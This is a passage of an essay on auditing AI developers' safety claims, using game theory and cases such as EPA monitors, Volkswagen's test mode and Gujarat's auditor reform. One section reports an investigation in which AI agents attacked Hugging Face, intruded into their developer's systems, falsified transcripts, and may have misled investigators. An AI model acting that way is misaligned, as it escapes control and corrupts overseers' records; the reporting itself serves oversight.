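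An auditor who sets the scope herself can concentrate on the activities with the highest stakes. Suppose 20 of the 200 are tests that decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. She could examine all 20 and draw her other 16 at random from the remaining 180. The expected penalty would then be $672 million for a false threshold result and about $60 million for any other misreport. This is better than a purely random draw if misreports about routine work seldom gain the developer more than $60 million. But the developer may guess how she classifies activities and label a threshold test as ordinary research.

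Choosing some files by judgement and others at random seems best, provided the developer gives the auditor its list of files before she draws the random sample. The developer still needs to know when she will arrive, so that it can arrange a desk and an account, but it doesn't need to know which files she will open.

### Polluters who know the schedule

No one has measured displacement among AI developers. The closest thing to a natural experiment on announced scope comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether counties meet its limits on fine particles partly by using monitors that run only one day in six, on dates it publishes before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution around 1,193 of these sites on both monitored and unmonitored days.

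Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was larger when the county was at greater risk of exceeding the legal limit for the annual average. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above that limit and disappeared when pollution had been far below it. Zou found no gap around sites that took measurements every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same one-day-in-six schedule but measured pollutants with no legal standard. The weather and the working week are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

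Local governments seem to have contributed. They were about 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data appear to have depended on the monitoring schedule, so most officials were presumably just warning people about bad air.

When the EPA retired a monitor, pollution rose on the days it used to take readings and barely changed on other days. Polluters had mostly been cutting back on monitored days, with little sign that they polluted more on other days to make up for it. The monitoring schedule therefore reduced pollution a little, but the official readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was. Similarly, if a developer followed its safety rules closely only during the weeks of an audit, the audit would have a small real benefit but produce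 a misleading report.

Counties with a lot of wood-products manufacturing were more likely to have large gaps. Zou suggests that this is because wood-products plants run at only about 60% of capacity and can shift work between days, whereas many power plants run around the clock and adjusting would be very costly. In the displacement condition, m is low for a sawmill and high for a power station.

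Zou doubts that a random schedule would be practical, because collecting the filters and analysing them in a laboratory is difficult at short notice, and local polluters might learn of dates chosen secretly in advance. More frequent monitoring looks more promising. At sites that took measurements one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did detect gaming at the sites in this group that were far from any daily monitor. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. Surprise checks cost an AI auditor less, because last month's test logs are already on a server and the auditor can choose which ones to examine on the day.

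### Firms that adjusted a different line

Ecuador's tax authority found that getting firms to correct one figure can make another less accurate. In 2011 and 2012 it sent notices to almost 8,000 firms that had reported less revenue than third parties, such as their customers and banks, had reported for them. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied how the firms responded. The notices concerned past tax years, so the firms could change only what they reported.

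Only 10–20% of firms filed an amended return. Those that did reported much more revenue, but for each extra dollar of revenue they also reported an extra 96 cents of costs, so their taxable profit rose by only about four cents. They most often changed the line for "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard for an outsider to check.

Some of those costs may have been real. In Carrillo and colleagues' model, the tax authority is suspicious of firms that report low profits on large revenues, so a firm that hides revenue has a reason to hide some costs too. Once the notice forces it to admit the revenue, it can also declare the costs. But the researchers doubt that laziness or honest error explains most of what they saw. More than half of the notices concerned discrepancies above $50,000, and 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all.

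Firms' corrections also depended on whether the notice included the revenue figure the authority had calculated. When it did, firms that adjusted their revenue closed 93% of the gap, and 36% of amending firms matched the figure exactly. When it didn't, they closed only 36% of the gap, which suggests that many were still misreporting in the correction. Similarly, an auditor who shows a developer which logs she already has will get an account that fits those logs. If she asks for the account before showing the logs, she can use them to test the developer's honesty.

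Ecuador's experience qualifies the encouraging result from Denmark about third-party reporting. Third parties in Ecuador could confirm a firm's sales but not all of its costs, so firms shifted their misreporting to the costs that nobody could confirm. Similarly, if a cloud company reported a developer's total computing power to a regulator, the developer could still describe an embarrassing safety test as product research. Enforcement in Ecuador was also weak, as the number of ignored notices shows, so a country with stronger courts might see less of this shifting.

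### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen designed certain diesel models to pass emissions tests without meeting the legal standard on the road. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The affected models went back to 2009, but the EPA did not issue its notice of violation until September 2015.

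More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars met the standard in them. Regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In the displacement condition, p was close to zero even for a car the regulator examined, and m was little more than the cost of writing the software, because the company could then copy it into every car.

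Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties over a scheme to sell about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The penalties came to about $7,300 per car. The prospect of such a penalty evidently didn't deter the people responsible, perhaps because they thought they were very unlikely to be caught.

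An AI developer could build something similar with less effort by applying strict safety filters to outside testers' accounts and looser ones to paying customers' accounts. The testers could examine the model for months and find it well behaved. To catch this, they would need to buy ordinary accounts without telling the company and compare the answers, much as a regulator might test a diesel car on the road.

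The cases of Volkswagen, Ecuador and the air-quality monitors show that displacement of misconduct happens, but they are weak evidence of how often. Researchers and regulators tend to look for it where they already suspect it, and no study would include a company that moved its misconduct without being detected.

### Safety work that follows the audit

A developer may respond to a partial audit without lying, by working hard on the dangers the auditor will measure and neglecting the others. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model this for audits that add random noise to their statistics so that nobody can identify an individual from them. In the model, the auditor divides limited accuracy and limited capacity for follow-up investigation among several kinds of harm. The developer sees the plan and then decides where to spend its effort.

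In one worked example there are three kinds of harm, each starting at a level of 1. The developer's effort x on a given harm satisfies

x = v × e^(−x)

where v is a score between 0 and 1 for how visible that harm is to the auditor. Effort x reduces the harm to e^(−x). If the auditor treats all three alike, v is 0.21 for each, and each harm falls to 0.84.

Suppose the public cares three times as much about one of the harms as about each of the other two, and the auditor devotes 60% of her follow-up capacity and 80% of her accuracy to it. That harm falls to 0.69, while the other two fall only to 0.95 each. The unweighted total is slightly higher than before, rising from 2.51 to 2.59, but the total weighted by public concern drops by about 5%. Displacement still occurs, but it shifts towards the harms the public cares less about.

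Burnat and Davidson also ran simulations in which they scored each plan by the harm that remained, giving more weight to harm the audit could not easily observe. Planning for the developer's response improved this score by 5–14% over an equal split when all harms mattered equally, and by 20–44% when they did not. Part of the larger improvement came from focusing on the important harms. Compared with an auditor who already did that, the improvement was 13–20%.

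These percentages come from a simulation with assumed costs. The paper proves that a strategic response makes matters worse in a simple case with two harms, but notes that the effect can go either way in other cases. Nobody has tested whether real developers respond like this, and the model leaves out concealment.

Still, it gives a good reason to announce an audit's priorities, since the developer will then work on them. An auditor should publish her plan if she wants to steer safety work, but should not reveal what she will check if she wants to catch false reports. She could do both by announcing which dangers she cares about most and drawing the individual files in secret.

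### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed public example of a partial audit at a frontier developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings from six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July but invited them back twice in August. METR took no payment, though OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

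The investigation covered a lot of material within its limits. The three investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI limited the audit to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had requested. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. They also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The end date suited a study of the attack on Hugging Face, because that was when the agents lost access to its systems, but it was much less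 suitable for finding out how often OpenAI loses control of its agents.

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. OpenAI had found the 1,196 with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From the results, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board during the week of the attack. This is good evidence about coverage, and few safety reviews offer anything like it. The investigators still couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request any data they wanted.

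Their sensitivity is harder to judge. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data and made up differences between datasets, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what seemed to be experiments.

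OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 of them to be published. The investigators say the report notes any other redaction important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions but not their main conclusions.

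Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, and the investigators would probably agree. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI was still working out what had happened when the outside investigators arrived, and waiting for it to finish would have delayed the independent account.

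The investigation was a weak deterrent to misreporting. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before it came out, and their task did not include checking its claims. If OpenAI had been hiding a different incident from the spring, the agreed dates and questions would not have led the investigators to it, though one of the nine researchers might have mentioned it by chance.

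## How developers and auditors adjust to each other

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of an audit. In practice, an auditor decides how often to audit, and she has little reason to keep paying for audits that find nothing. A developer that notices her auditing less often has more reason to misreport, which may lead her to audit more often again.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. In its simplest version, a developer decides whether to misreport a safety result while an auditor decides whether to audit it, and neither knows the other's choice. As before, misreporting gains the developer $100 million and the penalty is $1.2 billion. An audit costs the auditor $2 million, and catching a misreport is worth $20 million to her, perhaps because it improves her reputation. For simplicity, an audit always finds a misreport, and the penalty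 always follows. The figures are illustrative.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer misreports | Developer loses $1,100 million, auditor gains $18 million | Developer gains $100 million, auditor gains nothing |
| Developer reports truthfully | Developer gains nothing, auditor loses $2 million | Neither gains nor loses |

The auditor and the developer cannot both settle on a fixed choice. If the auditor always audited, the developer would report truthfully, so the auditor would be wasting $2 million on each audit and would stop. The developer would then misreport, and the auditor would start auditing again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing strategy.

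If the developer misreports with probability m, an audit earns the auditor an average of m × $20 million − $2 million, which is zero when m is 2/20, or 10%. If the auditor audits with probability a, misreporting earns the developer an average of $100 million − a × $1.2 billion, which is zero when a is 100/1,200, or 8.3%. So in equilibrium, the auditor audits 8.3% of the time and the developer misreports 10% of the time.

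The penalty appears only in the formula for the audit rate. If it doubled to $2.4 billion, the auditor would audit half as often, 4.2% of the time, and the developer would still misreport 10% of the time. A harsher penalty may reduce misreporting at first, but the auditor then finds less and audits less often. Misreporting then returns to 10%, the rate at which the expected benefit of an audit equals its cost.

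Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for a general version of the game between police and speeding drivers. He accused Becker and others of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a rational opponent as part of nature. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, unlike the chance of rain, which is the same however many people carry umbrellas. In his model, rewards for obeying the law fail just as penalties do, because the police respond to both by enforcing less.

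Tsebelis (1990) concluded in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that a government that wants less crime has to change what the police gain and lose. In the illustrative game, halving the cost of an audit to $1 million or doubling the value of catching a misreport would cut misreporting to 5%. Worse audits would increase misreporting. If the auditor recognised only 70% of the misreports she examined, an audit would pay for itself only when misreporting reached 14%.

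People don't behave quite as the theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play a version of the game in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half of them could steal money from one another. The rest could pay to inspect a possible thief and earned a reward for catching one. The penalty was either slightly larger than the gain from theft or five times as large. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the experiment, it reduced both, and seems to have reduced theft more.

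Rauhut and Junker attribute this to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. But participants had only 15 rounds at each penalty level, so the experiment may have captured their initial fear of the penalty better than the balance they would eventually reach. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game using mostly British research on criminal justice, also finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending. A higher penalty for AI developers would therefore probably reduce misreporting somewhat, but less than Becker's condition implies if auditors check less in response. A law can limit how much they cut back. Illinois will require an audit every year, so auditors there can't respond to clean results by skipping audits, although they could still read fewer files.

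### Announcing the audit rate

An auditor can avoid the 10% equilibrium by choosing her audit rate first and announcing it. If she commits to auditing a random 8.4% of reports, misreporting would lose the developer $800,000 on average, so the developer reports truthfully every time. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspection.

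Whether the auditor would want to make this commitment depends on why a catch is worth $20 million to her. Suppose first that she works for an agency that loses $20 million whenever a misreport goes undetected. In the original equilibrium, the agency loses an average of $2 million per report. If it commits to an 8.4% chance of auditing each report, it loses only the cost of the audits, about $168,000 per report. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows more generally that a player who can commit to such odds does at least as well as in the game without commitment.

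If the $20 million is instead a bounty, and undetected misreports cost the auditor nothing, she would do better to commit to auditing 8.2% of reports. The developer would then misreport every time, and she would catch about one in twelve misreports, earning an average of almost $1.5 million per report. A regulator that pays auditors for the misreports they find should therefore set the audit rate itself.

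A similar conflict appears in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a model of companies that must remove the influence of people's personal data from a trained AI model on request. Thorough removal makes the AI model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do it badly. The auditor decides how many tests to run and either announces the number beforehand or keeps it secret. She cares about the company's compliance, but also about revenue from fines minus the cost of auditing.

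Announcing the number of tests always leaves the auditor better off overall. However, if she puts enough weight on money, she announces fewer tests than she would have run in secret, and the company removes the data less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues also report that announced audits improved the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% compared with an auditor who ignores how the company will react. That figure comes from a simulation based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about frontier AI. The auditor in this study announces how intensively she will test, and the results give her no reason to reveal which files she will open. Revealing the files would let a developer move its misconduct elsewhere.

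### Making the commitment believable

Once a commitment to audit has deterred misreporting, every audit costs $2 million and finds nothing. The auditor is then tempted to skip audits and hope nobody notices, and a developer that expects this will not believe her when she announces that she will audit. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, mention that an enforcer can commit herself by signing contracts with staff or by spending the money in advance. A regulator could pay for a year's AI audits in January, with no refund for those that don't happen. It could also choose which reports to audit by public lottery, as Brazil did with its municipalities, so that everyone would know if an auditor skipped one.

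Paying for an audit in advance guarantees that it takes place, but the regulator would still have trouble seeing how hard the auditor worked, so the audit might not be careful. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor detects. Few detections might mean that there was little to find or that the monitor barely looked. In this model, raising the expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it lowers the most effort the authority can get from the monitor.

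A commitment can also stop deterring violations partway through the year. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The inspected party can see when she has used one. If she commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as she has an inspection left, but is free to break them once she has used the last one.

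Suppose the auditor can make one visit in four quarters, misreporting gains the developer $100 million in any quarter, and getting caught costs it $1.1 billion net of that gain. According to von Stengel's formula, the auditor should visit in each of the first three quarters with a probability of one in 15 and otherwise wait until the fourth. There is therefore a 20% chance that she visits early, and the developer can then misreport safely for the rest of the year. The auditor in this example could deter such misreporting by checking old reports as well as current ones, because next year's visit could then expose this year's misreports. Von Stengel's inspector can't do that, because she detects a violation only while it is happening.

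An enforcer sometimes does better by not committing in advance to a level of enforcement. Leshem and Tabbach compare a uniform promise to investigate with a policy of waiting to see how serious each offence is. In their example, an environmental agency investigates large oil spills harder than small ones, which gives polluters a reason to keep spills small. Waiting is the better policy when sanctions are low, because offenders then respond little to the promised level of enforcement. Sanctions may be low enough in California, which caps fines at $1 million. But waiting only works if the regulator can see the offence before deciding how hard to investigate, and it usually can't see a misreport.

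### Why reassuring reports need more auditing

An auditor can save money by making the probability of an audit depend on the report's content. In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend analysed a similar problem in contracts between investors and people with private information about their income. Someone who owes an investor a share of his profits has a reason to understate them, so the investor should pay to check low reports and accept high ones without checking.

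In the illustrative example, the developer gains by claiming that its model is below a danger threshold, so auditors need to check only reports that make this claim. Suppose 80 of 100 reports put a model below the threshold and 20 put it above. Auditing 8.4% of all 100 would cost $16.8 million on average. Auditing 8.4% of only the 80 would cost $13.4 million on average and deter misreporting just as well.

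Checking reassuring reports more closely than alarming ones goes against instinct, because an alarming report attracts attention and a reassuring one gives nobody an obvious reason to look further. Auditors may still need to examine alarming reports, for example to check whether the safeguards work. A developer might also profit from a falsely alarming report if exaggerating a model's abilities impresses investors.

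Townsend recognised that checking reports at random could be better than always checking certain ones, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png developed the case for random audits in 1989. In the illustrative example, auditing every reassuring report would cost twelve times as much as auditing 8.4% of them, without preventing any more misreporting. Random audits save money when the penalty is much larger than the gain. If the penalty were only $100 million, the auditor would have to check every reassuring report. Mookherjee and Png also found that people should receive a reward when an audit shows they were honest. A regulator could do this by refunding the developer's costs after a clean audit.

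*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) extends this approach to many people who each choose among several possible claims. The auditor should check higher-paying claims more often, and in the paper's simulations she hardly ever checks the lowest-paying one. Suppose that a developer whose model is at the worst of three danger levels could gain $60 million by claiming the middle level and $100 million by claiming the safest. With the illustrative penalty, the auditor would have to check just over 5% of middle claims and 8.3% of the safest ones.

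In this model, auditing at slightly below the necessary rate achieves almost nothing. In one example with two types of people, everyone with something to hide lies if the audit rate is below 25%, and everyone tells the truth if it is above. The change would be less abrupt among real developers, because they differ in how much they stand to gain from lying. Still, a regulator that saw no benefit from its first few audits shouldn't conclude that more would be useless.

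Das and colleagues also show how a limited budget can fail. Suppose there are 100 developers, of which 20 have safe models, and the auditor can afford eight audits. If everyone is honest, she can spread the eight audits over 20 reassuring reports, so each has a 40% chance of being audited, which is enough to deter a lie. But if all 100 developers claim their models are safe, the chance falls to 8%, just below the 8.3% needed for deterrence, and developers with unsafe models gain by lying. The same budget can therefore support universal honesty or universal lying. With nine audits, the chance would be at least 9% even if every developer claimed to be safe, so lying would never be worthwhile.

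The model assumes that no single participant affects the overall pattern of reports, but there are far fewer than 100 frontier developers. An auditor watching only five or six would easily notice if one changed its behaviour. However, each developer makes many safety claims, and the same dilution could occur if all of them started making so many reassuring claims that the auditor could not check them all.

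Das and colleagues find that a higher penalty lets the auditor do fewer audits without increasing misreporting. In Tsebelis's model, the auditor also does fewer audits when the penalty rises, but misreporting stays at 10% because she can't commit to an audit rate. If developers believe the auditor's commitment to a rate, a higher penalty saves money on audits and keeps developers honest.

### Audits that depend on past conduct

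In 1988 Winston Harrington tried to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules fairly often even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects the second more often, with larger penalties. The regulator can move a firm that breaks the rules from the first group to the second, and the firm must then pass an inspection for a chance to return. The threat of stricter treatment therefore gives firms a reason to comply beyond avoiding the immediate fine.

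Closer audits after a developer is caught could help where the law limits penalties. Suppose a developer would lose only $400 million if an auditor caught it misreporting, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is $40 million, too little to deter a misreport that gains the developer $100 million. If getting caught also led to three years of closer audits that delayed launches and cost the developer $250 million a year, the total loss would be $1.15 billion and the expected penalty would be $115 million, which is more than the gain.

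However, the firms in Harrington's model may keep breaking the rules while in the lightly inspected group and comply only after an inspector has caught them. A regulator may tolerate that with ordinary pollution, but a developer's first serious misreport could concern a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The scheme also gives a developer a reason to report small claims accurately for several years and then lie about an important launch. Past misreporting would be a sensible reason to audit a developer more, but a clean record shouldn't exempt its claims about the worst dangers from audit.

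### When it is safer not to know

A developer can't misreport a danger it doesn't know about, so it can avoid misreporting by not testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. If the developer learns of the danger early, it can quietly reduce the danger and avoid $20 million in later losses. Without an auditor, the developer can run the test and hide a bad result, so the test's expected value is 0.3 × $20 million − $1 million, or $5 million.

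Now suppose an audit makes hiding the result unprofitable. A bad result then also brings a delay that costs $100 million, and the value of the test becomes

0.3 × ($20 million − $100 million) − $1 million = −$25 million

The developer no longer runs the test. The audit has prevented a lie, but the public is worse off because the developer no longer discovers or reduces the danger. These figures are illustrative. The developer would still test if the delay were smaller or the benefit from early warning were larger.

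In 1997, the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman examined this kind of perverse effect in corporate crime, building on a 1994 paper by Arlen. A company that watches its employees closely deters some crimes but also uncovers evidence that prosecutors can use against it. If the company is liable no matter how carefully it watched, it may be better off watching less.

A developer can also keep running tests but write less down. Engineers might discuss a worrying result by phone, or a manager might ask for a summary that leaves out the individual runs. If this reduced the auditor's sensitivity from 70% to 50% in the earlier example with a 10.1% detection probability, the expected penalty would fall from $121 million to $86 million, making misreporting profitable. The people who understand the danger best would also lose the records they need to investigate it.

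No study has measured whether audits make AI developers test less. Measuring this would be hard, since a test may be missing because nobody has invented a good one.

### Compulsory tests and records

The most direct remedy is to make the test compulsory. In the example, a penalty of just over $25 million would be enough to deter the developer from skipping it if the regulator always noticed. That is far less than the $1.2 billion penalty for misreporting. A missing test is also much easier to notice than a false result, provided the regulator knows which tests to expect.

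Compulsory testing covers only the dangers a regulator has thought to test for. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and developers might treat it as the most they had to do. They could also run a required test with poor tools and too little time. Requiring them to put in the same effort as they do for their commercial benchmarks would make that harder. Keeping the compulsory list short could leave room for auditors to ask for new tests as new dangers appear. Even so, compulsory testing will work better for familiar dangers than for ones that only the developer's own engineers suspect.

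A duty to keep records would stop a developer from destroying evidence after running a test. California's rule on keeping unredacted documents is a start, but an auditor would also want the logs of individual runs and the developer's reasons for discarding any runs. A regulator could treat a missing log as a violation in itself, so that deleting one would no longer be an easy way to reduce the chance of a penalty.

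People who know that an auditor will read their messages may stop writing candidly about danger, and no law can make them record every conversation. Detailed records of dangerous abilities could also attract thieves. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on automatic logs and to ask engineers only for a short note when they abandon or repeat a test. These records would cause less self-censorship, though they would also reveal less about people's motives.

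### Rewarding developers that own up

A third remedy is to fine a developer less if it reports its own violation. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this need not weaken deterrence. If an offender who keeps quiet expects to lose p × F (the probability of being caught times the fine), the government can offer him a guaranteed penalty slightly below that amount for confessing. Offenders still expect to lose about as much as before, but the government no longer has to search for those who confess.

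In the earlier example, misreporting gains the developer $100 million and carries an expected penalty of $121 million. If the penalty after confessing were $120 million, a developer that had misreported would prefer to confess, but it would have done better to be honest from the start. If the reduced penalty were $50 million, the developer could misreport, launch on time, confess afterwards and keep $50 million. The discount therefore works only if the reduced penalty is between $100 million and $121 million. That range is narrow, and a regulator that doesn't know exactly what the developer gained could easily miss it.

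Reducing the penalty for developers that self-report can save a good auditor time, but it can't replace her, because no reduction works where detection is weak. The developer in the previous section expected to lose only $36 million for misreports outside the audit frame. It would confess only if the reduced penalty were below that, but a penalty that small would make it very profitable to misreport and then confess.

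The discount for confessing should also depend on when the developer confesses. A developer that corrects a false claim before launch has gained little from it, so the regulator can offer a large discount. Once the auditor has asked for the relevant file, detection is much more likely, and the developer would confess in return for almost any reduction in the penalty. The discount should end before that point, or developers will wait to see whether the auditor asks for the relevant file.

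The developer in the testing example skipped its test to avoid the $100 million delay that an honest report would cause, so lower penalties would not persuade it to run the test. Lower penalties are more useful after release, when a developer starts to doubt something it published in good faith. If correcting an old claim brings little or no penalty, the developer can investigate without risking a large one.

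A safe harbour goes further and protects a developer from some kinds of liability altogether if it has followed specified steps, such as running agreed tests and reporting the results promptly. Arlen and Kraakman favoured making leniency depend on whether a company had monitored itself, reported what it found and cooperated. Companies may do just enough to qualify, with a safety department that looks impressive but rarely finds anything. To limit this, a safe harbour could protect a developer that ran a thorough test and missed a danger, but not one that found the danger and concealed it. An auditor would still have to find out which had happened.

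## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds a false safety claim still has to report it, and she may lose the client if she does. In the illustrative example, a penalty follows 80% of the misreports she recognises. Suppose she reports everything she finds, and the other 20% go unpenalised because of regulators and courts. If she instead concealed half of her findings, the detection probability would fall from 10.1% to 5%, and the developer's expected penalty would fall from $121 million to about $60 million, well below the $100 million it gains by misreporting. Deterrence fails once she conceals more than about 17% of what she finds. The public is then in one respect worse off than with no audit, because it has a misleading clean report to rely on.

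Her own decision has the same form as the developer's. Let v be what she gains by concealing a finding, r the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and L what she would then lose. She reports honestly when

r × L ≥ v

Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor's firm earns a profit of $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the business for five more years if her report is favourable. Concealing a problem is then worth $15 million to the firm. If exposure would cost the firm $100 million but has only a 5% chance, the expected loss is $5 million, so the firm does better financially if she says nothing.

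### How auditors come to depend on developers

A developer that picks its own auditor can hire one known to be lenient, so it may never have to ask the auditor to conceal anything. If it also sets the fee, it can pay for too few hours for the auditor to find much. The hope of repeat business gives even an auditor who meant to be strict a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many AI assessors are small and could come to rely on a single company. An accounting firm with 200 clients paying equal fees loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, while an evaluator with four loses 25%.

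Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays for an assessment. In 2011 Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Consulting work can be worth more to an auditor than the audit. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. American law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company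 addressed the potential conflict in its press release. A harsh finding could hurt a product that another part of Accenture is promoting, though nothing suggests that the firm has softened one.

Shares and job prospects can give individual auditors a financial interest in what they find. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still hold shares in it that she can't yet sell. In a hypothetical case where she held $2 million of shares and her finding lowered their price by 2%, she would lose $40,000. The prospect of a job at the developer could easily be worth more, and it is harder to disclose because there may not be an offer yet.

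Auditors who refuse all payment still depend on developers for access. Developers decide who can study their unreleased models, and they often provide free computing credits to run them. METR lists only three assessments as having had no company involvement, all of them of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face attack worried about discouraging future invitations.

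### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured emissions on three visits and sent the results to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, required its teams to be recertified every two years, and allowed the regulator to bar firms that filed false reports. Yet a plant could buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

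Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
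- Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050, which kept the average at $900.

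The researchers also commissioned repeat checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the legal range, while the repeat checks put only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

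The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one. Since the firms were the same, the improvement came from their incentives. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, auditors still put 39% of plants just below the limit for boiler particles, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

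The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, and it did impose them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Honest audits would give a developer much less reason to change its behaviour in a state where the largest fine is $1 million.

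Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although auditors' reports in the second year suggest that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee does little if auditors can still take bribes. Repeat checks are a weak incentive if lenient auditors still win more clients, and random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

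### What a small market could copy

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy, since it works with any number of firms. Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but if there were only three qualified AI auditors and five developers, every auditor would be assigned to every developer again within a few years, and a developer could build friendly relationships with all three. Random assignment would still reduce the incentive to misreport. The auditor in the illustrative example concealed her finding to keep $15 million of business, but if a lottery decided next year's client, her report would no longer affect whether she kept that business.

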